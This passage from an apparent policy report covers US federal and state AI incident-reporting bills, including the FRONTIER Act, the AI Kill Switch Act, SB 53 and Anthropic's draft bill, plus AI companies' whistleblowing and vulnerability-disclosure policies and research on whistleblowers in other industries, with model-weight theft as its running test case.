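The bill would still not cover most of the publicly known attacks on leading providers. There is no public evidence that the 2023 intruder at OpenAI, the Google engineer, Hacktron or Cathedral accessed model weights. The bill would probably have required a report about the Hugging Face attack, as a loss of control, whereas SB 53 probably did not, because the attack injured nobody.

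The definition is also too broad in one respect, because it counts any unauthorized access to weights, however minor. A developer would have to report an employee who briefly opened a weights file without permission, and many such reports could make the serious ones harder to notice.

Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the Hugging Face attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the bill would keep incident reports confidential and require the Under Secretary to restrict them to staff who need to see them. Congress and the President would get an anonymized annual summary, the first due by January 2028.

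State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and to sue developers that broke the reporting rules. The bill does not forbid them from speaking publicly about the reports, although the Under Secretary could set procedures for sending them the reports securely.

Audits might do more to expose a hidden theft. Each year, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it had followed its safety framework, including its rules for protecting weights. The auditor could examine all relevant records and question staff. The developer would have to publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, though it could redact details to protect its cybersecurity. The audits would address the main weakness that Americans for Responsible Innovation found in SB 53.

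The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would not stop thieves from using a stolen model, because it would bind only the developer.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other federal proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Companies would have to report these incidents to the department within 15 days, and penalties could reach $2 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast.

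Reportable incidents under a proposed House bill include a loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering it to others. A provider would therefore not have to report the theft of an unreleased model, because the model earns nothing from customers.

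The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either, even though Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. One could argue that the test ended when the models left it.

According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), the bill would require companies to preserve forensic records, the logs and other data that investigators need to work out what happened. This would be useful for any incident the bill covers, because a duty to report is hard to enforce if a company can delete the evidence.

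Moran had already introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in June. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists him as its only sponsor. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed that developers promptly report "material" safety and security incidents, including failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A theft of model weights would fit her proposal much better than the Kill Switch Act, but the proposal is a policy framework, not yet a bill.

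### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

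Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, objects that the draft would stop states from requiring developers to report incidents, publish their safety plans and tests, or submit to independent evaluation. He says this would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the draft as similar to the FRONTIER Act but with stronger preemption and transparency rules and weaker enforcement.

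Anthropic's account largely confirms what critics say about incident reporting. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a defence posted by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", but named incident reporting as an area where a common federal standard makes sense. States would keep their whistleblower laws, child protection rules and common law on liability.

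He called the draft a translation of proposals that Anthropic had been making for months, which it had shared with a small number of congressional offices. He also promised to revise the preemption clause to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model, but he did not promise to let states keep their own incident reporting rules.

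Anthropic had previously viewed state laws more favourably. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, although it preferred federal rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In June 2026 it wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", quoted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. These positions are consistent with the draft only if the draft would be a strong federal law.

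Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done. But he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives the government little power to write detailed rules and makes it harder to halt a dangerous model. He adds that a company might reasonably want to limit those powers if it feared that a hostile administration would abuse them. Wiblin agrees that Anthropic has reason to fear this, given its conflicts with the Trump administration, but he would respond by leaving more power with the states.

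That defence explains the limits on shutting down models better than it explains the limits on state reporting laws. A federal official could misuse an order to halt a company's best model, but California seems less likely to do similar damage by receiving a confidential report.

The draft's effect on the test case would depend on how it defines an incident. Baker Botts reports that the draft draws on the language of California's AI laws. If the draft copied SB 53's injury condition and also overrode the state laws, these rules would not require the provider to tell anyone in the United States about the theft, and no state could change that.

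### One national rule or stricter state rules

Federal law can displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would preempt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce laws that apply to every industry.

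A court might have to decide whether the word "new" refers to the date of a state law or to any state duty that goes beyond the federal ones. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, writes that the bill would take precedence over new state laws, but Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which already exist.

The case for one national rule is partly practical. From January 2027, if a stolen model caused a death, the provider could have to report it to New York within 72 hours, to the EU within 10 days and to California within 15 days, while its security staff were still looking for the intruder. Each office that held a description of the break-in would give attackers another place to steal it from. A single federal office could also notice that the same group had attacked several developers, which three states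 might miss if each received only one report.

The technology industry makes a broader economic argument for federal preemption of state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in working out what a few companies would save by filing fewer incident reports.

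Cimino wrote that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation at either the state or federal level. If he is right, Congress may not pass a national reporting duty unless it also preempts state law.

Supporters of state laws can reply that Congress has been slow. California's reporting duty has been in force since January 2026, while the FRONTIER Act is still in committee. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze in an earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals. They warned that the industry would use such a clause to get state laws struck down in court.

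A national rule would also depend heavily on the administration enforcing it. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican lawmaker's AI bill, which would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An administration with these views might not pursue a developer that failed to report. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue.

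President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, he issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order does not repeal SB 53, so the company in the test case still has to obey that law.

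Preemption could also weaken protection for employees, even if it left whistleblower laws in place. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports that her employer has violated its safety framework. If federal law displaced the duty to have that framework, she would have no state violation to report. She could still rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which also covers violations of federal law. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft contained whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but Trahan's July summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none.

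For the theft in the test case, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than California's law and apparently New York's, so replacing them with it would be an improvement at first. But states could not later add requirements of their own, such as making developers tell the public about a theft or report the theft of research secrets as well as weights.

Trahan's revision would avoid that problem. On 19 November 2026 she released a new summary that replaces the ban with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal Act and override weaker ones. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

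A federal minimum standard would leave companies with some of the patchwork they complain about, but it could remove much of the duplicate paperwork without preempting state laws. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer could then report once, to the federal government. Other states could adopt the same arrangement and still add duties where they found the federal rule too weak. This seems better than banning stricter state laws, since it reduces duplicate reporting, the most concrete complaint, and lets states close gaps like the injury condition.

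Deciding which state laws are more protective would be harder. A state might require reports within 24 hours, but only after an injury. That law would have a stricter deadline than the FRONTIER Act but a narrower definition of an incident. Courts might strike down the entire state rule if they compared the laws as a whole, but might keep the shorter deadline if they compared each provision separately. Unless the bill's text settles this, companies and states would have to litigate it.

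Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November, Saxena reported. By 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Lieu would reject a bill that stopped states from going further, and he is drafting his own bill to set minimum federal standards for testing, auditing and disclosure. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will enter the House in January.

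## Company policies for employees and outside researchers, as audits and surveys describe them

An employee who learns that her company has hidden a theft usually must first decide whether to report it internally. The company's own rules largely determine what happens next.

OpenAI was the first leading provider to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements. Anthropic published a policy limited to one subject in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), for which Gitau and colleagues wrote their amendments, reported in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

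In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked xAI why it kept its whistleblower policy private. xAI answered that the policy applied only to its own employees. This is a weak reason for secrecy, because most staff policies apply only to employees. Google signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives publishing the whistleblower policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). Because publication is only an example, Google has not broken a commitment by keeping its policy private.

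### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their staff

OpenAI's first policy was three pages long (OpenAI, 2024). The company replaced it with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The description of Anthropic's policy comes mainly from AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
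|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Violations of law or company policy, including rules on security and AI safety | The same, plus any concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society | Suspected violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Channels | Manager, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line, a reporting service | The same, plus Compliance and the security investigators | A reporting tool from the firm NAVEX |
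| Who handles a report | Unnamed "dedicated functions"; some reports go to the board's audit committee | An investigation team for misconduct; Compliance and subject experts for AI safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer |
| Anonymity | Yes; staff may not try to identify the person | Yes; OpenAI says it has no access to identifying metadata | Yes |
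| Honest mistakes | Protection even if the concern proves unsubstantiated | Protection if the employee had a reasonable belief | Suspicion is enough to make a report |
| Regulators | OpenAI does not forbid reports to them | Staff may go to them without telling OpenAI, which promises not to retaliate | Protection for external reports, as Anthropic described its policy in a survey |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that the company adds safeguards, including security measures, when a model reaches certain capability levels. An engineer could therefore use this channel to report that the protection of a model's weights had fallen below the promised standard. Separate policies cover fraud, harassment and other misconduct, and Anthropic had not published them when AIWI wrote. Anthropic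 can also rewrite the framework, as it did in February 2026, and each revision changes what staff can report through this channel.

AIWI credits Anthropic with publishing its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. There was no scandal, but SB 53, which requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, was about to take effect. The law doesn't require companies to publish their policies, so Anthropic still did more than it required.

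The two versions of OpenAI's policy treat mistaken employees differently. In 2024 OpenAI promised protection "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated". The 2026 version omits those words and defines good faith as a reasonable belief. It would probably still protect an engineer who mistook an authorised transfer for a theft. It might not protect one whose worry was sincere but poorly founded, although SB 53 requires only good faith from people who use the internal channel.

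OpenAI has strengthened its promise about regulators. It now tells staff that they are "always free" to go to an outside authority, and lists Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline among the options, but not journalists or outside safety researchers. An appendix for EU countries sets out when the Whistleblower Directive protects someone who goes to the media.

OpenAI's policy also covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, but the company asks them to report to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. The policy mentions former employees only in its EU appendix, even though OpenAI's best-known dispute was with people who had left.

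### Reporting a hidden theft inside the company

Suppose the provider in the test case had OpenAI's 2026 policy. The executives already know about the theft, so the engineer's complaint is mainly about their silence. OpenAI defines misconduct as a violation of law or company policy, or a workplace health and safety risk, and SB 53 doesn't require the provider to report a theft that has injured nobody. Unless the silence broke another law or a company rule, the engineer would have to raise it as an AI safety concern.

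OpenAI handles these concerns differently from misconduct. The Compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI does not consider this process a formal investigation. In the test case, the executives had the authority to decide and knew the facts, so Compliance could conclude that they had made a proper business decision and close the matter.

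It could also send the concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is probably what the engineer would want. But the policy gives her no right to insist on this, no appeal, and no deadline for an answer. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but both promises appear in the procedure for misconduct.

OpenAI's 2024 policy would have been worse for her. The company said it would refer complaints about business or policy decisions to the teams responsible for the subject, which could have included the people she was complaining about.

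Under Anthropic's policy, the engineer would have to argue that the theft, or the way the company handled it, broke the Responsible Scaling Policy. Her report would then go to the officer in charge of that policy or to the company's president, either of whom might have taken part in the decision to keep quiet. SB 53 requires large developers to share such reports with their directors every quarter, which might help her more than the company's own procedure.

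OpenAI's policy is not to punish anyone who takes a good-faith safety concern to the authorities, even if no one has broken a law. This promise goes further than Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which might not protect an employee who warned the FBI about weak but legal security.

A court would probably not enforce this promise. AIWI points out in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that American technology companies normally employ people at will, so they can dismiss an employee without giving a reason. Standard contract disclaimers usually preserve that freedom regardless of internal policy. The policy may therefore be weakest where it goes beyond the law, because no statute protects the employee there.

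OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. However, Anthropic openly supported one such law, SB 53.

The 2026 policy also contains rules that OpenAI could use against a whistleblower. It lists as misconduct the use of unapproved communication channels, unauthorized disclosures to third parties, and taking documents out of the company's IT system "unless protected by law". If an engineer copied the transfer logs to her own laptop before going to the FBI, her protection would depend on a court finding the copying lawful.

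Less than nine months after publishing these rules, OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said it had not approved their use of Signal. The policy supports the company's claim that it had a rule on the subject. But the document can't show whether OpenAI applied the rule to everyone who used Signal, or whether it kept the promise on the next page not to retaliate.

### When the company's lawyers hear the report

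Critics of OpenAI's first policy objected most to the role it gave the company's lawyers. Staff could take a concern to any member of the legal team, which also answered questions about the policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that this created a major conflict of interest, because the same team would have to respond for the company if an employee's complaint became a dispute.

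The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises against using internal channels, especially if lawyers run them. AIWI quotes the center's warning that company lawyers are "required to act in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower".

Telling the company's lawyers has some advantages. They are often the only people who can persuade executives that a plan is illegal, and a company has an interest in hearing about a violation before a regulator does. But this helps only if the law supports the employee's position. In the test case, a competent lawyer in California might correctly tell the executives that they had no duty to report the theft, and the engineer's report would then have led to a legal opinion that favoured silence.

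OpenAI's 2026 policy partly addresses the objection. Compliance now manages the Integrity Line, tracks each concern and tells the employee who raised it about the outcome. Before OpenAI assigns a misconduct report to a team, it checks that the team has no conflict of interest.

AIWI calls this a partial solution, because OpenAI doesn't explain how independent Compliance is from the legal team, HR and the executives. The legal team is still one of the reporting channels, and a group called Security Legal may lead an investigation. The investigator also has to discuss the findings with a manager to agree on the outcome.

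AIWI also points out that OpenAI has not promised to waive attorney-client privilege for discussions of employees' reports. This privilege keeps a client's discussions with its lawyers out of court. If the engineer lost her job and sued, the company might be able to withhold conversations with its lawyers that would show why it dismissed her.

### How far to trust the audit

AIWI carried out the most detailed public audit of these policies. It compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU Whistleblower Directive and with the best-practice principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. It also checked OpenAI's claims against the Future of Life Institute's data on company practices. Six outside experts contributed to the analysis and reviewed it. They included a San Francisco employment lawyer and a professor who leads work on the international standard for internal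 whistleblowing.

The audit identified seven priority problems and made 13 recommendations. In a preliminary reading of the 2026 policy, AIWI found that OpenAI had "significantly or partially" addressed eight of the recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. AIWI describes two of those three improvements, the role of Compliance and the separate category for safety concerns, as only partial.

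It is also unclear how much the audit accomplished. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the findings arrived.

AIWI found several SB 53 duties missing from the new text of OpenAI's policy, including monthly updates to the employee, quarterly reports to directors and an annual notice of employees' rights. It accepts that OpenAI may do all of these things without mentioning them in the policy. The company could satisfy the notice requirement with a poster, for example. Any audit of documents can miss practices, good or bad, that the documents don't mention.

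AIWI exists to help whistleblowers, and two of the six reviewers came from the German organisation that hosts it, so OpenAI might fairly call the auditors sympathetic to one side. But the policies are public, so anyone can check the auditors' reading of them.

AIWI thinks that companies that keep their policies secret are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI, but this is harder to check. There is some support for it in Google's case, since an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands placed Google in the bottom three, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. For the other companies it is a guess, because a large, long-established company could have a good compliance department and still see no advantage in letting outsiders grade its rules.

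Figures on how companies use their policies would be better evidence than the policies themselves. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many people complain of retaliation, and what share of whistleblowers leave afterwards. No major AI company published these figures when AIWI compiled its comparison, while 54 percent of the 70 Dutch firms in a 2024 study published statistics on their cases. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, which could produce such figures for it to publish if it chose.

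A low number of reports could mean that a company had few problems or that its employees didn't trust the reporting channel. The share of whistleblowers who leave the company would be more informative, especially compared with turnover among colleagues in similar jobs.

### What employees say about the channels

AIWI also interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies, and reports that a large share of them didn't know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One person wrote in an anonymous survey that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using an official channel, rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took training on how to report.

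If that last account is accurate, even learning about the policy could mark an employee as a potential complainant. Publishing the policy would easily solve this problem, since employees could read it at home.

AIWI doesn't say how many interviews it conducted or what it counts as a large share, so these accounts show that some employees are unaware of the channels or distrust them, but not how many. A larger survey is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results but will not rank the companies, which removes one reason for staff to make their employer look better or worse than it is. It relies on its recruitment method to verify where respondents work.

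Volunteers may still differ from their colleagues. Someone whose complaint was ignored has more reason to fill in a questionnaire about complaints, while someone who is frightened may not trust a promise of anonymity. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is stronger. If 60 of a company's 6,000 employees answered and 45 of them didn't know how to report a concern, the share of all employees who didn't know could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to more than 99 percent.

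The Future of Life Institute's index relies partly on a questionnaire that each company fills in about itself. In the round published in November 2025, Anthropic and xAI said that they had private policies, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic also described who its policy covered and how it protected confidentiality. Outsiders could not check these answers against the policy because it was still secret.

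The institute also found no public reports of retaliation at Anthropic since its previous edition that summer. This is mildly reassuring at best, because there would also be no reports if threats had kept employees silent.

AIWI has also collected cases of insiders who spoke up, six of them named and 16 anonymous. It says that anonymous reports through journalists have overtaken public disclosures within a year. Employees can learn from these cases what others went through, but not how often internal reports succeed, because successful ones seldom become known.

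### What outside researchers may report

A company may ignore or threaten to sue outside researchers who investigate it. A disclosure policy sets out where to report flaws, which kinds the company wants to hear about and what researchers may do while looking for them. Many policies also contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral is partly about whether Cathedral followed such rules.

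Many AI companies have no policy for receiving vulnerability reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, used product lists from the market research firm Gartner to identify 264 companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities. They searched the companies' websites and the main bug bounty platforms and found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the companies, or 36 percent.

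The other 64 percent includes companies that offer only a contact address. An earlier count found that 72 percent of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, had bug bounties, so AI companies have a lower rate even by a looser standard. Piao and colleagues suggest that many AI companies are young and put growth before security.

The researchers divided the 168 policies they found into standard parts, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Only 48 companies, 18 percent of the total, mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers coded all 422 relevant passages for these companies. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

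They then worked out how often policies accepted reports of each kind of problem:

| Kind of problem | Share in scope |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as access to private data | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model's abilities through its public interface) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 80% |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads) | 71% |
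| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safeguards) | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 17% |

These percentages cover at most the 48 companies that mention AI, so the last row represents no more than eight companies. The general pattern makes sense because a company can repair a faulty access control in a day, but nobody knows how to stop a model from ever inventing a fact. Paying a bounty for every invented fact would also be expensive.

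Company policies most readily accept reports of ordinary security breaches, which would include a flaw that exposed model weights. An outsider who found such a flaw at a leading provider would usually have a clear place to report it. Piao and colleagues classify 46 companies, typically model developers, as proactive because they specify which AI reports they want. Another 115 have a policy that does not mention AI. The remaining 103 are classified as restrictive, mostly because they have no reporting channel.

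The researchers also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. They linked 320 of its 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 to 47 of the companies. Most of these incidents involved harmful or false content, while the policies, like academic research, focused on technical flaws. The companies also tended to clarify their rules on AI after researchers and real incidents had raised the issue.

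A database built from public reports will contain many offensive answers and few thefts of model weights, however common each is, so this mismatch doesn't show that the companies have the wrong priorities.

### How companies have answered researchers

Companies that invite reports may not reply to them. Piao and colleagues review earlier studies in which bug hunters often complained about slow responses, disagreements over how serious a flaw was, and a lack of feedback. In one case, researchers told several makers of commercial language software that invisible characters could mislead their models. They got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

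Providers seem to have responded better to a flaw called Whisper Leak, which could let an eavesdropper guess the topic of an encrypted conversation with a chatbot. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models from major providers and found the risk severe for 17, including models from OpenAI, Mistral and xAI. They told providers about the flaw and worked with them on the first countermeasures.

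The figure of 28 counts models, several of them from the same company, so it doesn't give the share of providers that acted. Google and Amazon had less reason to hurry because the flaw affected their models less. McDonald and Bar Or tested three kinds of defence, and each reduced the risk without removing it.

Both researchers work for Microsoft, which was one of the affected providers and a company the others had good reason to take seriously. An independent researcher with the same finding might have waited longer for an answer. Users also depended on the two researchers to publish, because an eavesdropper who only watches traffic leaves no trace in a provider's logs. The providers could reduce the risk for future conversations, but they could not tell customers whether anyone had eavesdropped on earlier ones.

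## What studies of other industries show about whistleblowers and breach notices

Employees have rarely blown the whistle on AI companies, so nobody can yet measure what a reward or an anonymous hotline would achieve at those companies. In other industries, which have a longer record, researchers have collected whistleblowers' histories, tallied who exposes corporate fraud, and compared American states before and after they passed breach notification laws.

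These results may not apply to a leading AI developer. Few people there know any given secret, and much of their pay is in shares. The conduct they consider dangerous may be legal, and the harm they fear may not have happened yet.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker studied people who had reported wrongdoing in other industries to learn how a government should design a whistleblower office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, Wikipedia's and that of the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. More than half involved organisations with over 10,000 staff.

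For each case, the study used interviews, news reports and academic articles to fill in 58 fields, such as whom the whistleblower told first and what seemed to motivate them. Where the sources were unclear, the study gives a range. Seventeen of the 30 whistleblowers certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the retaliation rate is 57 to 67 percent.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
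|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost the job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Had to overcome fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Had to overcome doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |

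The lists contain only people whose reports had some effect and who became famous for them. Beri and Baker accept that this probably explains why so few sought anonymity. It may also distort the retaliation rate. Dismissals make better news stories, which would raise the rate, but employees whose companies frightened them into dropping the matter would never reach the list, which would lower it. Even in a random sample of 30 people, 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent.

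The figure for moral motives may be too high, since few people tell a reporter that they acted for money or revenge. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering what the person stood to gain. They also cite an earlier study of 26 people who had reported drug companies. Those whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, although all had brought lawsuits that could pay them a share of the proceeds.

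Moral motives probably matter at AI companies too. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI. But he is also on the public record because he spoke, and neither his case nor those of the 30 can show how many colleagues shared the worry but decided they couldn't afford to act on it.

Half of the 30 people first told someone inside the organisation, and at least 25 eventually told someone outside it. The Dodd-Frank Act would not protect those first internal reports, because it requires a report to the SEC first. An AI engineer would probably also start internally, since her managers can fix a security problem fastest and outsiders may struggle to understand it.

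### Who exposes corporate fraud

Beri and Baker studied whistleblowers, so unsurprisingly nearly all the people in their study were insiders. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) instead took all the reported fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and looked at who had brought each one to light. Large companies were those with more than $750 million in assets, according to Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (2010).

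In a 2007 version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with uncovering 19 percent of the fraud cases, industry regulators with 16 percent and the media with 14 percent. No group accounted for more than 20 percent. People and organizations with an explicit mandate to detect fraud found 35 percent of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards.

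Employees would probably account for a larger share of exposed thefts at AI developers than of exposed corporate frauds. Fraud distorts a company's accounts, which investors, auditors and journalists can examine, but a copied weights file leaves them nothing to examine. An industry regulator can't expose the theft either unless someone has told it.

The 19 percent also comes only from frauds that somebody exposed. Frauds that employees knew about but nobody exposed are not counted, so the study can show who exposed the known frauds but not how often employees who know about a fraud report it.

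Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by who has access to information and who gains from revealing it. Employees have the best information, but the researchers, quoted in Business Ethics, say they "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The main exception was employees who could bring a qui tam suit, in which a private person sues a company for defrauding the government and keeps part of the money recovered. Journalists also had a strong incentive, but only in large cases. The theft of a leading developer's next model would certainly be a large case, but American law would not protect an engineer who told a reporter about it.

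### What rewards do

Whistleblowers can earn rewards through qui tam suits for frauds against the government but not for frauds against shareholders, so comparing the two helps test whether rewards matter. Dyck and colleagues found that the money influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits, and concluded that Congress could gain by extending such rewards to corporate fraud in general. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of money, because companies that sell to the government may differ in other ways. For example, officials may inspect them more often.

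Experiments can measure the effect of rewards better, since a researcher can offer a reward to some participants and not to others. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Niklas Wallmeier, who found that rewards make people in experiments more likely to report wrongdoing. This is consistent with the evidence on fraud. But participants in an experiment rarely risk their careers, so the size of the effect may be very different in a real company.

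The evidence is less clear on whether money crowds out moral motives, and Wallmeier's review suggests that experiments on this question conflict. For example, an engineer who would have reported a theft out of duty might hesitate if her colleagues could say she did it for the money.

The 30 case histories can't settle it either, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal procedure that could have paid them, and anyone put off by the prospect of a reward would be missing from the sample. The experiments show that money works, even though conscience looks far more important in the case histories. Both findings can be true if rewards mainly bring in people who would otherwise have stayed silent. Beri and Baker's conclusion that the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks is reasonable but not certain, because the experiments conflict.

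False reports are a more practical worry. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. These figures give an idea of how much sorting a reward programme requires, though they don't show the success rate of that year's tips, because a case can take years. Beri and Baker argue that what matters is how often false reports lead to penalties, rather than how many people submit them. Companies that expected penalties whether or not they obeyed the law would have less reason to obey it.

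An AI office would receive far fewer tips than the SEC, because far fewer people work at leading AI developers than at the companies the SEC oversees. Each tip could also be harder to check. An accountant can compare a claim of fraud with the company's books, but an official who hears that someone has copied a model's weights needs access to transfer logs and an engineer who can read them.

#### How much a reward would be worth to an AI engineer

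Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty similar to the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, or a higher share if that would make the reward too small. They draw on economic theory, in which the best reward rises with what the company gains by breaking the law and what the employee loses by reporting it. The reward must also stay below the penalty, or an employee and her company could break the law together, report it and share the surplus.

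The percentages give very different results under existing AI laws. The maximum penalty for failing to report an incident under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so the employee would get at most $100,000 to $300,000. That is less than a typical Anthropic engineer earns in a year, according to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite. It is also a small fraction of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Such a reward would persuade hardly any employees to risk their equity.

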